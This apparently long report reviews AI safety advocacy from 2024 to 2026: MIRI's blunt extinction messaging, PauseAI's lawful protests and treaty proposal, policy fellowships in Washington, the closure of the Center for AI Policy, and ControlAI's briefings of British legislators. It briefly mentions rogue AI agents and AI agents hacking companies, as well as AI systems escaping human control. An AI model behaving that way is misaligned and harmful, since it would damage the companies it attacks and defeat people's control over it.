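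This is in tension with what Soares had written a year earlier. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to the book, he called it "too clever by half" for people who fear superintelligence to talk about job loss or bioterrorism instead. MIRI can answer that its writers give their honest views on jobs and do not hide their views on extinction. That is a real difference, and StopWatch is probably still candid. But MIRI had evidently accepted that many people need a reason other than extinction to start listening.

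MIRI also moved closer to the activism it had declined in 2024. In June 2026 it advertised a march in San Francisco and urged supporters to ask their representatives to back an international halt, which was still its demand. It made the case for a halt in the Washington newspaper *The Hill* that spring, and at a public debate with Soares on the panel, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson supported a treaty banning superintelligence. Soares (2026) wrote *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, one of two opposing essays for the news site Zeteo, in September. Gioino (2026) profiled him for *Fortune* in October in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reporting that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

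In an update late in the year, MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It connected this with a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from chief executives and more than a thousand employees, and the incidents with rogue AI agents. MIRI did not cause any of these events, though it had spent two years preparing material for such a moment.

### Does the case for candor hold up?

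Duleba's claim that other groups privately agreed with MIRI is only partly right. Some people were certainly holding back. Before the book came out, the MIRI post *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reported that more people than its author had expected were willing to publicly endorse a book with such a blunt title, which suggests that they had kept their views to themselves until somebody asked. But according to Collier, most researchers in the field take the danger seriously while rejecting MIRI's certainty and its belief that present research is nearly useless. Those researchers may be saying what they think when they speak more mildly than MIRI. MIRI also filled a narrower gap than Duleba implied. Hundreds of experts had already signed a statement using the word "extinction" in May 2023, though few established organizations were asking for a halt.

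Some anecdotal evidence suggests that officials respond well to frankness. Soares recalls dinners where other guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and a sitting elected official answered that he was more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps within three years. In his experience, direct talk of superintelligence goes over far better than talk of deepfakes. He also argues that people who push a concern they consider secondary tend to make slightly odd arguments for it, and that listeners notice. That seems plausible to me. But an official who comes to dinner with Soares has probably already thought about the subject, and officials who were put off by the message are less likely to have told him. In December 2025, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which arguments worked.

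The timing of a message may also matter more than its bluntness. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the Anthropic researcher's resignation post of September 2026, which drew over 100 million views within days, with a similar post by a departing OpenAI researcher in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. He saw no obvious difference in the argument and attributed the gap mainly to a change in the political climate. If he is right, MIRI lost less by its quiet year than it might seem, since even a blunter and busier MIRI would have struggled to be heard in 2024.

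MIRI's claim that only the full message can produce a strong enough law is the most persuasive part of its case. Rules on deepfakes or chatbot-assisted bioterrorism would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and it is hard to imagine governments halting a major industry for a reason nobody has told them. Soares adds that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. But a worldwide treaty also takes years, and if only a few are left, passing a modest law may do more good than failing to pass an adequate one. The argument also works only for people who already think a halt is necessary. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent might reasonably prefer testing requirements, and would not be hiding anything by asking for them.

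Duleba conceded that MIRI might find itself "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but bet that a reputation for straight talk would be worth more later. The bet looks decent so far, and candor evidently did not shut MIRI out. By the end of 2025, Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, a MIRI researcher had spoken to a scientific advisory board at the United Nations, and, as Stewart (2025) reported in *MIRI Newsletter 124*, the institute had hired a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council. But a group that wants to help draft next month's bill needs closer and more regular access than invitations to speak provide.

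Many people who share MIRI's worries think its demand is unattainable. Collier reports that mainstream safety organizations consider the proposed chip controls impossible to implement, and ruinous for the world economy if governments did manage it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the book's opening parts the best introduction to the risk for a general audience but suggests skipping the last part, partly because it considers the recommendations there poor. MIRI has responded by working out the details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. MIRI has also collected statements by Chinese officials that it reads as signs of willingness to cooperate. This work helps answer the objection that nobody knows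 what a halt would look like. It gives much less reason to think that the United States and China would sign such a treaty, and neither had come close by December 2026.

Others fear that alarm discredits the cause, and a few claim that it encourages violence. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* described Yudkowsky as one of the most controversial figures in the AI debate because he called for radical measures such as military strikes on rogue data centers. Transformer's *Book Review* wanted an effective warning about AI but concluded that the book was too flawed to be one. Soares admits that he and Yudkowsky are not experts in politics, but he says that friends in the policy world spent years on the gentler approach and, as far as he can tell, achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence. MIRI has not succeeded by that standard either, and it concedes in its description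 of itself that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". Still, the fear that alarm discredits the cause looks exaggerated after the book, since Shanahan, a skeptic, rejected the forecast of extinction but took the proposals seriously.

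## PauseAI keeps to small, lawful protests, from February 2024

MIRI left street protests to others, mainly PauseAI, the volunteer network Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. PauseAI's 2024 protests were tiny, with about 20 people at the one in London in May, but they got more press coverage than their size would suggest. Turnout in London reached about 300 in February 2026 and about 1,000 that November. Many of the February marchers were protesting about issues other than extinction, so the bigger crowd's message was less clear.

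### What PauseAI wants

In its proposal of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty among all members of the United Nations to set up an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. Companies would need the agency's approval to train any model above a fairly low size, for example one billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Above a much higher threshold, they could not train a general-purpose model unless they could guarantee its safety. A model would cross that threshold if it had more than a trillion parameters, took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Inspectors would look for secret training runs by tracking chips, visiting data centers and monitoring energy use.

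PauseAI acknowledged in its proposal that people might never learn to make such systems safe, in which case the pause would become a permanent ban. The group also wanted the United States, or even California alone, to pause at once, but it accepted that no country would do so for long while its rivals continued.

GPT-4 soon stopped being a useful threshold because companies were already selling better models. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had removed it from the headline demand and was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", which is less exact but will not go out of date.

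PauseAI uses protests to build public pressure for a treaty. Its leaders think that many politicians privately accept the danger but do nothing because their voters are not pressing them. According to the group, a member of the European Parliament said at its Brussels conference in February 2026 that she agreed with PauseAI but needed more public support. A protest shows politicians that some voters care enough to give up an afternoon, and the coverage brings in recruits. The group also expects a crisis at some point, and wants trained volunteers ready to turn the alarm it causes into a specific demand.

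In *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the group's director, Joseph Miller, described the most hopeful version of its plan. He imagined an AI disaster, short of extinction, after which a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister opens talks on a global pause. One reader put the chance of this at about 0.5 percent, by multiplying a 50 percent chance that the protests keep growing, a 10 percent chance that a suitable disaster happens and a 10 percent chance that the government then acts. Miller replied that he put the chance of such a disaster at 30 percent and thought a government would be fairly likely to act after one. If "fairly likely" means 50 percent, the same calculation gives 7.5 percent. Neither had much to base these numbers on, but in both estimates the plan depends heavily on an event that PauseAI cannot bring about.

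Others in the field doubted that starting early was worthwhile, arguing that a protest movement that is still small after many months usually stays small. Supporters replied that an existing organization matters most when something goes wrong. In Germany, for example, an established environmental movement was ready to organize mass protests after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

### Structure, money and the rule against breaking the law

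PauseAI is a federation that had groups in more than 15 countries by 2026. Its global body coordinates campaigns and gives new national groups their initial funding. PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is a separate organization that works with the others only informally. Meindertsma led the global body until Maxime Fournes, who had built up the French group, took over around the end of 2025.

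The global body operated on less than $600,000 in total between 2023 and mid-2026, under 4 percent of what the Future of Life Institute spent in 2023 alone. The British group cost about £100,000 a year. According to Miller, it had about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. In spring 2026 the global body could pay for the British group only until the end of June, and its own funds were due to run out in October.

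PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law in its name. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the founders of the more radical StopAI left PauseAI because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. The rule suits the people PauseAI hopes to attract, who are probably more willing to join a lawful protest than to risk arrest. Many of its British members had never campaigned for anything before, and Miller wants the group to appeal to a "silent majority" who are not very political.

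### The protests of 2024

Two people came to PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. That October, PauseAI organized protests in seven places in six countries. The announcement was titled *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*.

On 12 February 2024 a few dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The company had just removed a ban on military uses from its published policies, and the protesters wanted it to give up military work and stop trying to build AI that matches humans. Military work was a promising subject for a protest. Two years later, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

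The largest effort of the year came on 13 May, a week before the Seoul summit. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted protests in thirteen countries, about twice as many as the previous October. In London, about 20 people stood outside the government's science and technology department and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". Their motives varied. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had lost work since ChatGPT appeared, but said she had come mainly because she feared what future systems might do. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, told the crowd companies that mistreated workers and stole other people's writing could not be trusted.

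A full article in *TIME* is a lot of coverage for a protest of 20 people. Gordon also gave much of her space to extinction, including the warnings from Hinton and Bengio and LeCun's disagreement with them. Timing probably explains this more than turnout does, since editors wanted stories about AI policy the week of the summit. Similarly, many news outlets covered a small protest in May 2023 because it took place where Sam Altman was speaking, the day after he had met the prime minister. Without a summit or a famous visitor, the 20 protesters might have gone unnoticed. The London group seems to have held no sizeable protest in autumn 2024, since a reader's list of its turnouts goes from May 2024 to a poorly attended event in February 2025.

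In its coverage of the May protests, WIRED reported that PauseAI's members disagreed about tactics. Some used the group's public chat server to discuss sit-ins at AI companies' offices, or chaining themselves to the doors. Elmore was more concerned with who should be in the movement. She wanted to include artists and writers whose income was at risk, and argued that nobody had to decide which harm was worst, because a pause would address all of them. Meindertsma largely agreed, and saw the artists' losses as an early sign of worse to come. The leadership decided against sit-ins and kept to lawful protest, but the question of allies came up again in 2026.

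Elmore also fell out with much of the field she had come from. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal to effective altruists for donations, she argued that useful technical safety research would come only after a pause, and that effective altruists were the hardest people to convince because they had the most invested in the current approach. She expected growing public support for a pause to change their minds.

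### Do such protests work?

PauseAI's organizers were open about not knowing whether protests would work. *The International PauseAI Protest*, which made the case for joining their October 2023 protest, suggested that it might widen the Overton window but called the impact uncertain. The most detailed attempt to answer the question is *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Its author, who had taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only ten hours on protest research in general, so the study's history is more reliable than its advice.

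In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what genetic modification was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. The rise followed the mad cow disease crisis, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the arrival of the first GM crops, although the first two had nothing to do with GM food. Governments began to ban individual crops in 1997, the big supermarkets dropped GM ingredients over the next two years, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from 1999 to 2002. The campaign achieved this without huge crowds. The study found no demonstration in the tens of thousands, and some of the best-known actions were small stunts, such as activists dressed as superheroes taking over Monsanto's headquarters.

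This is encouraging for PauseAI in two ways. Small protests can get attention, and they work best when the public is already uneasy, as it was about AI. The other conditions were missing:

- Anti-GM campaigners had allies in power, including Green parties in several governments. In 2023 no governing party supported a pause.
- A European government could ban a crop by itself. PauseAI wants a treaty among all countries, including rivals that each fear falling behind. The study considered only a temporary pause by the United States, which is a much easier goal, and still thought it unlikely in the short run.
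- GM food offered shoppers little, so they gave it up easily. Many people like using AI, and supermarkets have no equivalent in the AI industry.

Unlike PauseAI, anti-GM activists also broke the law. They blocked ships and destroyed crops in the field, often in secret, to make experiments more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and *Go Mobilize* attributes part of the drop to the destruction. Nobody knows how much the lawful part of the campaign would have achieved alone, so the precedent supports PauseAI's methods less than it first appears to.

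The studies of other movements that *Go Mobilize* reviews mostly find that violent protest achieves less than peaceful protest, which supports PauseAI's strict rule against violence. They disagree about peaceful disruption, such as blocking an entrance, with some finding that it raises public support and others that it lowers it. Experts in one survey rated well-chosen disruption as the most important factor within a protest group's control. A few studies find that a disruptive group can increase support for moderate groups in the same cause, but they concern climate change and animal rights. AI may be different, because a blockade could alienate the many safety researchers who work at the targeted companies, whereas campaigners against Monsanto had no allies inside the company.

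The evidence is that large and varied protests do better, unless the protesters are divided. The sociologist Charles Tilly similarly argued that a movement impresses politicians by looking worthy, united, numerous and committed. PauseAI's leaders have adopted his list, but for them being numerous conflicts with being united. *Go Mobilize* advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, since slogans like "10% chance of extinction is too high" rarely bring people onto the streets. It recommended artists as allies but was doubtful about groups that campaign against present-day harms such as biased algorithms, because some of them despised the idea of extinction risk, which one had called "corporate-funded junk science".

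### The London march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK did much of its work in 2025 with politicians. More than 60 of them signed its August open letter, which criticized Google DeepMind for failing to keep its safety commitments. Miller notes that Google had not shown Gemini 2.5 Pro to the government's AI Security Institute before release but did show it the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may not have caused that change. The group also helped to arrange a parliamentary debate, and one of the MPs who used its notes later proposed an amendment it had drafted. Its street protests were still small, with a few dozen people at the one outside Google DeepMind that summer.

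In February 2026 PauseAI tried the kind of alliance that the GM study had cast doubt on. Its main partner was Pull the Plug, which Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up a few months earlier with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Pull the Plug campaigns mostly about harms AI already causes, and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. On 28 February the two groups and several smaller ones marched from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google.

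Transformer estimated that about 300 people were at the protest at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, refers to "thousands", which no other count supports. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. *MIT Technology Review* and *The Independent*, among others, covered the protest.

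The joint demand was mild. PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* asked the head of every AI company to say publicly that he would support a pause if all the others paused too and independent auditors verified it. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, Demis Hassabis had already said he supported one in principle, so the demand was unlikely to change much, but both groups could march in support of it.

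The marchers had many different complaints. Transformer found that one of the most prominent was the environment, especially data centers' water use. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had brought a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". One speaker, who had won a court case against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, and at least one marcher gave it as his main worry. But *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, written by a marcher who still liked PauseAI, described the event as mostly about bad billionaires. He probably would not come again if PauseAI shared the organizing with a group he disliked.

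Miller says the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so the alliance roughly doubled the crowd. That would mean about 150 people each, though he thinks the figure is a little low for PauseAI because many people supported both. PauseAI's leaders also report that people who had come about present harms arrived at the idea of a pause on their own in the discussions afterwards, and the Extinction Rebellion volunteer described the march as "asking for a pause". But someone who wants a pause because of data centers would presumably be satisfied by a law on data centers, so such supporters enlarge the protests without adding much pressure for a treaty on frontier AI.

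Miller also used the march as evidence that PauseAI UK's protests were doubling in size about every seven months. A reader objected that half the marchers were not there with PauseAI UK. Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 means doubling every seven months, but counting only 150 of the marchers lengthens that to nine. Miller conceded that nobody should take the exact figure seriously. He added that turnout depends strongly on how much work the organizers put in, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of public concern.

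### Separate marches in late 2026

In September 2026, PauseAI got the kind of event it had been waiting for. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after news of AI agents hacking companies and an Anthropic researcher's warning of a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days.

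On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, put the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young, and said the marchers demanded a treaty to stop the training of the most advanced models. One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Even if all the marchers had signed up in September, they were only about one in twenty of that month's recruits. Still, the crowd was more than three times the size of February's, and PauseAI had organized the march without Pull the Plug.

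Pull the Plug held its own march two weeks later, on 5 December, with Extinction Rebellion. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported hundreds of people behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but did not mention extinction or a pause. Pull the Plug had evidently not adopted PauseAI's message after working with it in February.

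These two marches are the best available test of whether PauseAI needed the coalition, and they suggest that by November it did not. The counts are rough, and the result might have been different before September, when few people were thinking about extinction. In February the alliance gave PauseAI a crowd large enough for national newspapers to notice, but it also confused the message for one afternoon. That was probably worth doing once, but a permanent alliance would have been harder to justify, since PauseAI's partners cared less about the treaty than about any other part of its program.

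In the United States, a broad coalition that did not list PauseAI as a partner used the extinction warning. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters on 20 October as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development. The sign-up page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quoted a warning that AI "could kill all humans" and listed partners including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

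## Policy groups work quietly with governments, 2024

While PauseAI protested outside government buildings, other AI safety organizations had people working in government. Early on, they helped produce a White House order on AI and government institutes that test AI systems. They had much less success in Congress and did little to keep catastrophic risk in public view. Their advisers spoke mostly in private, and in public they tended to use milder language than MIRI or PauseAI.

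### How the advisers got in

Few congressional aides know much about AI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of specialists who work temporarily in Congress or a federal agency, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits these specialists, called fellows, for AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Fellows work under the office's senior staff, explain the technology to them and sometimes help draft bills. Some stay on, including one whom the Senate Commerce Committee later hired full-time.

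*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation, found more than a dozen of these AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for help with AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the research that officials read. It had given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and in spring 2023 it gave $15.5 million to RAND, which has long advised the US government. That April Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in the Biden White House, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.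 RAND said this was because the plan was not yet final. Alstott also testified publicly in September. After hearing him and others, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul".

In *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, Bordelon credits RAND with a key role in drafting the executive order that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report the results of their safety tests.

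The new AI safety institutes let people from the field become government officials. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. While at OpenAI, he had helped develop a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, and he then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. A year before his appointment, he had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in five. According to press reports before the appointment, some staff at the institute's parent agency objected to his links with effective altruism. Britain's institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. These jobs gave people who feared a catastrophe a say in how governments test AI, but they also took some of the field's most credible voices out of the public debate, since civil servants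 can hardly campaign.

### What the exposure cost

Politico quoted several critics of the fellowships. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on laws that mattered to their funder. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected a licensing law to entrench those companies, and feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted the fellows' backers fully disclosed.

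Open Philanthropy replied that the rules it favored would cost the biggest companies most, and Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Horizon said it pursued no policy goals and did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk.

The complaint about disclosure was the strongest. Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's page no longer included that wording. The suspicion that the network worked for the AI companies is harder to support, because the companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it.

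Within days of the story, Lazzaro (2023) told readers of *Fortune*'s AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Yet Horizon does not seem to have lost access. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine placements with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House.

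The network's reputation suffered lasting damage. The Examiner repeated Stretton's charge and asked whether a fellow had shaped Senator Jim Banks's bill on chip exports. Banks's office did not answer. In 2026 the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quoted a *New York Post* article in which the head of a pro-industry group accused the same donors of "pushing AI doomerism". Such articles would have had less to reveal if the groups had been open about their funding and purpose from the start.

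The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy did become more open. Both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, which put their lobbying on the public record, and each spent close to $100,000 on it in the last three months of that year. Critics told Bordelon that this too was a smokescreen, meant to head off competition and other kinds of regulation.

### Two years of meetings in Congress

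The fullest account of such lobbying comes from Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, who described the center's work in 2025 while trying to raise money to save it. His judgments may be somewhat too favorable for that reason, but he also reported many disappointments. In under two years, the center held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news items. It never had more than ten employees, and only two of them were lobbyists.

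A typical meeting lasted half an hour. To reach staffers with no particular interest in catastrophe, the center also held panels on subjects they already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education, and invited them to happy hours with researchers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI, and one staffer said of a demonstration, "that's terrifying".

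Green-Lowe wrote that the center met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. Nearly all the meetings took place in the second year, so there were at most about 100 a quarter, for 535 members and some 250 committees and subcommittees. He estimated that an ordinary staffer who covers several subjects has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which a single meeting could use up.

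The center's main document was a model bill, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal to Republicans. In the revised version, the developer of a highly advanced system would have to hire a private auditor. A small government office would check the audit and could block the system's release. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter, so officials would know who was accumulating them. Groups of victims could sue after a disaster causing at least $1 billion in damage. The government could step in at once if a system was escaping human control.

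No member of Congress introduced the center's model bill, but three offices accepted its edits to their own drafts, for example to protect the financial independence of safety officials. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington etiquette. None of the three bills passed, in a session when Congress passed very little. The center also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only group listed as a supporter of one that would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who is ordering synthetic DNA. Endorsing a bill takes very little effort, so the absence of other groups suggests that very few people were lobbying on these risks.

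The center did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe said that when the subject came up, staffers responded with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", whereas proposing mandatory audits got the center invited back to meet more senior people. He guessed that Congress would consider a moratorium only after months of protests as large as those against the Vietnam War, though a smaller movement might be enough if there were firm evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would join. The center did want the government to be able to order a pause, and thought its bill would provide the staff and information it needed.

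Green-Lowe got blank stares when he made a demand, whereas MIRI's anecdotes of officials responding well to frankness are about describing the danger, so the two experiences need not conflict. His Center for AI Policy was frank about catastrophic risk, moderate in what it asked for, and polite to its opponents. Its *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* concedes that industry "should absolutely have a seat at the table" before it criticizes how companies use that seat.

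### Why the center closed

In 2024 several donors promised the center six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, MIRI and several others declined to fund it. By May it had about $150,000 left and costs of $1.6 million a year, and it closed that year.

The funders gave Green-Lowe few reasons. Some preferred other projects, some no longer believed that politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the center was a poor use of money. In his seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that the big donors employ mostly academic researchers, who undervalue political work, and that they judge applications too informally. Tax law also made fundraising harder, because donations to a group that mainly lobbies are not deductible and many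 foundations cannot easily make them.

Tristan Williams, who had worked on the center's policy team, held much the same view when he began writing an account of the closure, but he changed his mind as he wrote. People who knew the funders told him the center's own mistakes had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. It lacked technical expertise, had hired too fast and had put people in jobs that did not suit them, and two of its founding members had left early. He also found that funders set a very high bar for advocacy because they worried that a clumsy group would make AI safety a partisan issue or use up the little time policymakers had for it. Nobody he spoke to thought the center had done more harm than good.

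A potential donor had raised a similar worry when Green-Lowe appealed for help, saying that if every major funder had passed on a group, they might know something that outsiders didn't. The worry was reasonable, and other advocacy groups did find money. Open Philanthropy, for instance, made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was evidently willing to fund lobbying. But that group concentrated on more moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary standards, and its milder message survived, whether or not the funders intended that. Williams knew of no other advocacy group that promoted strong legislation and gave catastrophic risk as the reason.

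### Are there too many researchers?

Green-Lowe complained more broadly that the field had three researchers for every advocate and needed the reverse. He used organizations' websites and LinkedIn to count people working on AI governance in the United States. He grouped fellows and policy analysts with researchers, counted communications and government relations staff as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees and most professors. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

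The count is rough, but no plausible correction would make advocates the majority. He left out his own ten colleagues, who were about to lose their jobs; counting them all as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. He also excluded the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI, who would have raised it. He kept the list of names semi-private because many of the organizations valued discretion. Some of them, he wrote, presented themselves as ordinary think tanks, and others wanted to avoid controversy or attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz.

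His argument depends on how many steps separate a piece of work from its goal, which he took to be changing the incentives of AI companies. Legislators and regulators can change those incentives directly. Advocates are one step away because they have to persuade the legislators, and people who draft bills for the advocates are two steps away. A paper that comments on somebody's proposal is three steps away, and a general survey of the risks is at least four. Each step can fail. Support work is also worth more when it helps more people, and it is worth little when the few people it supports have no time to do the direct work.

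Green-Lowe's argument is weakest where it assumes that research matters only through professional advocates. Alstott had a researcher's job but took a licensing plan to 40 staffers himself, and his employer helped write an executive order. Green-Lowe allowed for such cases by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which still left almost three researchers per advocate. He had no data for either figure. A paper can also stay useful for years, while an office loses the benefit of a meeting when the staffer who attended changes jobs. A headcount therefore cannot show the right ratio of researchers to advocates. It does make his practical point plausible, since he kept meeting people who lacked basic facts that required no further research. In December 2024, people in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing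 whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

Others argued that advocacy can backfire in a way that research rarely does. One reader pointed out that advocates had gone to the Biden administration because it was in power, and that its adoption of their ideas was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe largely agreed, and thought advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. On the forum LessWrong, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* made a complaint like his in April 2025, and a reader replied that about 15 percent of the forum's new posts were already about governance and outreach. But those posts were written for other people in the field, and Green-Lowe was objecting to that focus.

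In the summer of 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, restated the argument that the bottleneck is political will. His reason was that AI companies do not apply even the safety measures that researchers already agree on. He estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums had not reached the lowest level on his scale of awareness. He wanted at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

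One reader doubted that today's measures would work on future systems that keep learning after release. Segerie replied that people would find out by applying them. A professional lobbyist agreed with his main point but questioned his focus on what policymakers believe. The lobbyist wrote that politicians in the United States look for money and votes, and that safety groups were bound to lose the contest over money. If the lobbyist is right, sending more people to the same offices would not be enough.

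### When neutral advice stopped working

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025. He credited the inside strategy with the British safety institute and the Bletchley summit, which had both followed from Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with safety advocates. He thought the strategy worked because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI, were grateful to anyone who could explain it, and accepted the warnings that came with the explanations.

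By 2025, he argued, policymakers wrongly believed that they understood the subject, which made them much harder to brief. The advisers were also no longer neutral. An aide could find out in minutes which side someone had taken over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, and Republicans associated the whole cause with Biden. From then on, advisers needed voters who cared, a party that had adopted the cause, or proposals modest enough to pass without a fight. Other lobbies had these, but AI safety had none of them. Many voters approved of regulation when asked, but hardly any ranked it among their priorities. He advised against simply renaming the cause, and against seeking small victories in the states that would tie it to unpopular laws.

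In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that the most advanced AI systems had "freaked out" even him, and he called for regulation. A year later, while co-chairing the House task force on AI, he said that being scared was no basis for a law and that he needed to know exactly which harm it would prevent. By then IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had started lobbying against strict rules. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, about 15 times the Center for AI Policy's annual budget.

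Green-Lowe's meetings are evidence against part of Leicht's argument. In 2025 a member of the House still did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's reasoning from its internal numbers, and the director of another member's local office asked for something explaining what a data center is. Advisers could still make a first impression in those offices. Leicht is probably right about party leaders and the committee members who write AI bills, and wrong about the average legislator. But access to average legislators helps the advisers less, because party leaders decide what comes to a vote.

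### ControlAI talks to British legislators about extinction

ControlAI also met legislators privately, but told them openly that AI might cause human extinction. From late 2024 to May 2025, its staff briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The staff then asked each member to support a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement referred to the scientists' warning about extinction and said that superintelligence would endanger national and global security.

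About a third agreed. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* reports the same rate, probably from the same campaign, and says the result greatly surprised people in AI safety because the campaigner had no political network. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed. In Canada, one ControlAI employee brought together a cross-party group of members of Parliament who signed a similar statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

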